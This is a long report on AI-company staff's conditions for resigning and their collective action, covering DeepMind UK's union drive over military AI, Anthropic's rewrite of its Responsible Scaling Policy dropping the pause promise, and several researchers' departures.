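Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's British offices voted in April to seek recognition of their union, with 98% in favour, Computer Weekly reported. Only union members voted, so the result is little evidence of what the rest of the staff think. When the campaign became public in May, DeepMind replied that there had been "no vote to unionise", meaning no ballot of all the employees the union would represent.

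The organisers wanted Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* reports that they gave management ten working days to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. The right to refuse would matter most to someone who had signed the 2018 pledge. It would let them avoid participating in weapons work without quitting, though it would not settle whether their other work amounted to supporting it.

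On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). John Chadfield, an official of the Communication Workers Union, later complained that management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while a DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to order a ballot. About 1,000 employees would qualify for representation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200. As of 1 December, the vote had not yet taken place.

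Winning recognition would not give the union a say over military contracts. When a British union is recognised through this procedure, the law only requires the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. Steinhorn reports that Google's lawyers make the same point. The union would have to persuade the company to discuss anything else, perhaps by making it damaging to refuse.

That was the purpose of the threatened "research strikes". In May, organisers said that DeepMind staff around the world were considering refusing work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, presumably while continuing the rest of their jobs. The target is well chosen, because a strike would slow the part of the business where falling behind would hurt Google most. But research often goes for weeks without a breakthrough, so managers might not be able to tell a strike from an unproductive stretch.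 Strikers would be fairly safe if they kept quiet, but they would put little pressure on Google unless they announced what they were doing, which would show managers whom to punish.

No research strike appears to have taken place. The organisers had set no date and named no event that would start one, so staff who kept working broke no promise, and the threat counts as *never tested*. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but added that she was not saying DeepMind's staff were close to one. Her own absence in April, which she took as sick leave and holiday, is the closest thing to a stoppage that has been reported.

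## Anthropic: written conditions for quitting and the dropped promise to pause

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic in 2021, is the clearest known example of an AI company employee with personal conditions for quitting, because he published them in advance and responded when they were tested. When critics later suggested that Anthropic had met one of the conditions, he explained why he thought it had not. Google's senior researchers, by contrast, have not said publicly how staying at the company fits the weapons pledge they signed.

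### Four reasons to quit

Hatfield-Dodds posted a sample of his conditions in the second half of 2025, during an online argument about whether Anthropic had really put safety first. He had written some of them down before he joined, and others when a new subject came up. He said he would quit if:

- he came to think that Anthropic was bad for the world on balance;
- the company abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust "without a good replacement";
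- there was a "severe or willful violation" of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), or the company misled the public about it;
- he lost trust in the integrity of the leadership.

Hatfield-Dodds kept the full list private. The sample specifies an action but no deadline, and he alone judges whether Anthropic has met a condition. He made it a rule for judging not to count his pay, or the donations he had pledged, as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

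The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body of up to five trustees. Its special class of shares entitles it to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, and Anthropic consults it before changing the RSP. The trust is meant to stop the company from gradually putting shareholders' profits ahead of everyone else's interests.

Anthropic could hardly abolish the trust in secret, so this condition is close to a hard line, although people could still disagree about what makes a good replacement. Its main weakness is that Anthropic could keep the trust and ignore it. One commenter argued that something like this had already happened, because the trustees used little of their great legal power, did not treat the trust as a full-time job, and had left the board without outside expertise in AI safety. The commenter suggested that the trust employ its own researcher inside Anthropic, someone with no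 equity whom the company could not fire.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that the trust was a backstop, not a day-to-day manager, and that he had seen no problems with it. Even if the commenter was right, Anthropic had not met the condition, because a passive trust still exists. An employee worried about a passive trust could choose a different condition, such as the trust going a year without meeting staff below the executives.

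Version 3.2 of the RSP, from April 2026, newly allows the trustees to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and requires their approval of the reviewers the company chooses, according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The condition about the trust therefore counts as *never tested*.

### What Anthropic had promised

The RSP condition came much closer to being met. When Hatfield-Dodds posted his list, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in effect. In it, the company promised to put adequate safeguards in place before training or releasing any model that could cause a catastrophe.

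The policy matched levels of danger to levels of protection. If a model could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree to make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and against theft by criminals, a level of protection it called ASL-3. If the company could not provide ASL-3 at once, it could use stopgaps that were just as strong. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete it. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security was ready.

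Anthropic expected that a model that could help a national weapons programme would need stronger protections, called ASL-4, but it had not yet defined them.

Two passages made the promise weaker than it sounded. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of the danger levels without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy, from 2023, had reserved this exception for an "extreme emergency". The other passage let the board change any part of the policy after consulting the trust, as long as Anthropic published the new text before it took effect.

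### What version 3 changed

The board used that power in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps the ASL-3 protections but drops the general promise to pause. The stronger protections are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic would need to know a great deal about its rivals to recognize either situation, so the promise may seldom apply. In April the company added a sentence saying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best,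 but this does not commit it to pausing. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. Staff with ordinary clearance can read these reports unredacted, whereas under version 2.2 Anthropic promised most of them only summaries of the equivalent documents. An employee who has pledged to quit over a violation is therefore more likely to notice one, although Anthropic now has fewer promises to break.

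Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had reached a danger level. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that it was high. Anthropic also said that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that a company acting alone might be unable to provide the strongest protections, since the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

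Anthropic's main argument was that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund also say that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had reached a danger level could have forced Anthropic to take very expensive precautions or pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

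### Did the change meet the condition?

After version 3 appeared, a critic cited Hatfield-Dodds's list and asked why dropping the policy's central promise was not a wilful violation. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but the critic doubted that the procedure was what made the policy valuable. If Anthropic could drop the promise once it became too burdensome, the critic asked, what would count as a violation, short of Hatfield-Dodds deciding that the whole company was bad for the world?

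Hatfield-Dodds answered that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". He gave five examples of real violations:

- going ahead with a risky model because competitors' models are risky too, without the approval of the board and the trust;
- breaking the promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead;
- knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report;
- hiding too much of a risk report from outside reviewers;
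- retaliating against an employee who reports a breach.

He also denied that Anthropic had dropped the promise because of its cost. He objected to version 2 because he thought following it would not have led to good outcomes, given that governments had done less than he had hoped in 2023 and 2024 and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. A bad enough update could have crossed one of his other lines by making him think that Anthropic was bad for the world or that its leaders lacked integrity, but he thought this update was an improvement.

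He has the stronger argument if "violation" is taken literally. The old policy included rules for how the board could change it, and nobody has shown that the board broke them. He also answers the critic's question with his examples, because an employee could think Anthropic was good for the world and still resign after catching it lying in a risk report.

But the answer exposes a flaw in the condition, which changed when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Four of Hatfield-Dodds's five examples concern rules that version 3 introduced, and only the ban on retaliation was already in version 2.2. A company that wanted to train a forbidden model could change the rule first and then train the model without violating it. A condition that looked fairly hard would therefore have protected him only against a company that breaks its rules without changing them first, and otherwise he would have to rely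 on his other conditions, which are soft.

A second critic thought most people had taken the RSP to mean "we won't do this", not "we won't do this unless we publicly change our minds first". The critic argued that Anthropic had either broken an implied promise to stick to its commitment or, if people had misread the policy, let much of the public believe something false, which would meet the other half of the condition, about misleading people.

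The first half of that dilemma is less convincing than the second. A document that explains how its authors may change it does not imply that they never will. The old footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of competitors, and Williams and Freund had already thought the company unlikely to pause in practice. But the footnote applied only once a competitor posed a serious risk. Anthropic did not say that this had happened, and the board changed the policy without using the exception.

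The criticism that Anthropic misled people is much harder to dismiss. Williams and Freund, who ended up fairly positive about version 3 of the policy, write that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded that people could easily have got this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Another critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of people who had made important plans because of such promises.

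Hatfield-Dodds is not known to have answered the second critic. Anthropic could have misled people about the old policy even if, as he believes, the new one is better. He could reply that the company let a misunderstanding persist without intending to deceive anyone. Whether that would be enough depends on whether "severe or willful" applies to misleading the public as well as to violations. A reader asked him that question in 2025, months before version 3, and he never publicly clarified it.

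Anthropic dropped the promise just as it seemed about to become harder to keep, which invites suspicion, but the timing does not settle the matter either. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3 took effect, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached another of the old danger levels, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher. Reaching that level would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had the risks from misaligned models under control, but not a pause. Karnofsky also says he had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025.

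The outcome is *trigger disputed*. Someone who reads "violation" literally could call the condition never tested, and someone who thinks Anthropic deliberately misled the public could call the pledge broken. Hatfield-Dodds has at least explained himself publicly and said what would still make him leave, which is more than Google's senior signers have done. His reasons include how little governments have done, which he could not have known when he joined in 2021, and the carelessness of competitors, which anyone writing conditions at an AI company could have expected.

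### Wording that would have settled it

Hatfield-Dodds could have avoided most of the dispute by saying whether he meant the policy as it stood when he wrote or whatever policy Anthropic had later. The two wordings would have led to different results in February 2026.

| "I will give notice within 30 days if..." | Result when version 3 took effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic breaks the RSP in force at the time | Not met |
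| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, even by a proper vote of the board | Met, with notice due by 26 March |
| Anthropic trains a model in circumstances where version 2.2 required a pause | Not met, as far as outsiders know |
| a person I have named decides that Anthropic misled the public about the RSP | Up to that person |

The second wording is the clearest, but it would have obliged him to resign over a change he considers an improvement. An employee who wants to allow for good changes could make a smaller promise, such as publishing an explanation within two weeks if Anthropic weakens its commitment to pause. They would then have to address the change publicly but could keep their job.

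The third wording depends on the dangerous act itself, so Anthropic could not avoid it by rewriting the policy. But it would become harder to apply over time, because version 3 redefined several of the old danger levels and Anthropic no longer has to report whether its models have reached them. An employee using this wording would need to keep a copy of version 2.2 and find colleagues willing to help apply it.

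The fourth wording takes the decision away from someone with a stake in the company. Version 3 contains a good standard for choosing who should decide instead. Outside reviewers of the risk reports cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, or relatives, romantic partners or housemates who work there. Almost any employee with shares would fail that test, including Hatfield-Dodds if he has any. If Anthropic would not trust such a person to review its risk reports, an employee has reason to be wary of deciding for themselves whether the company has crossed their line.

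In March 2026 Anthropic published a new reporting policy that lets staff make informal inquiries about possible violations of the RSP, as well as formal reports. Someone with a condition like Hatfield-Dodds's could use it to ask about an ambiguous phrase before having to decide whether to quit.

### Equity and the person deciding

The other Anthropic employee known to have published a condition for quitting is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose condition concerns his freedom to write. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he took the job because he thought working there might be the best way he could help. No public evidence suggests that the company has stopped him from writing, so his condition remains untested.

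Carlsmith's plan to stay financially able to leave helps most with the fear of running out of money. Without a salary, $1 million in savings would last ten years for someone spending $100,000 a year, but only two and a half for someone spending $400,000. But living modestly does not change how much unvested equity a person loses by resigning, and an employee who doesn't need another $10 million could still find it hard to give up.

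Hatfield-Dodds deals with this by resolving not to count the money. He is probably sincere, but people often don't notice their own motivated reasoning, so the money may still influence him. His mention of pledged donations is more useful because it also rules out the excuse that leaving would cost good causes money.

A stricter view is that anyone who wants to judge Anthropic fairly should hold no stake in it. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in the company, partly to avoid biasing his thinking and public statements in its favour. After version 3 came out, one critic complained that people were debating its merits at length without mentioning how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain from a stock market listing.

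Refusing equity would remove an employee's largest financial reason to stay and make their defence of a decision like version 3 much easier to believe. The salary, the friendships and the wish to believe that their work is good would remain as reasons to stay. Refusing would also be extremely expensive at a company whose staff hold millions of dollars in shares on average, so few people are likely to do it.

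### Two resignations without a known condition

Nobody is publicly known to have left Anthropic because of version 3. The closest departure in time was that of Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team and resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before the new policy took effect. He wrote that the world was in peril. He said he planned to study poetry and move back to Britain, "letting myself become invisible for a period of time".

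He is not known to have given version 3 as a reason for resigning, or to have said beforehand what would make him leave. His resignation could still have been a protest against it, since a senior safety researcher may well have known that it was coming. A PC Gamer writer found his announcement so vague that they joked about his stock having just vested. Someone who had published a condition for quitting could have pointed to it, leaving less room for such guesses.

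PC Gamer also noted that Harsh Mehta, Behnam Neyshabur and Dylan Scandinaro had recently left Anthropic. All three seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry, which makes their departures look more like ordinary job changes.

Jacob Coxon's reasons were much clearer when he resigned in September 2026. He left because he feared that racing would make the company compromise on safety. Anthropic had expressed a similar concern when it explained version 3. It concluded that it should not promise to stop alone, because a careful company might not be able to stay careful while its rivals raced ahead.

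Coxon had been at the company for four months, so he must have joined in about May, when version 3 was already public. He therefore can't have resigned because Anthropic had dropped a promise that attracted him to the job. He left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested, giving up shares he had only begun to earn. An employee who has stayed for years may have much more to lose, and closer friends among their colleagues.

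After he resigned, two current Anthropic employees replied to his post in agreement, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted stricter rules for AI, also agreed and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon insisted his warning was not a "marketing stunt", a charge sceptics often make when people at AI companies call their products dangerous.

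The two colleagues took some risk by agreeing with him in public. In the RSP, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which ban criticism of the company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. But that does not guarantee that the two will stay on good terms with their managers. Neither is reported to have said they would leave too, so staying would not have broken a promise.

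By early December, no other employee was publicly known to have quit over the same concern as Coxon. Anyone considering it in September had a strong reason to wait, because Anthropic listed its shares two months later.
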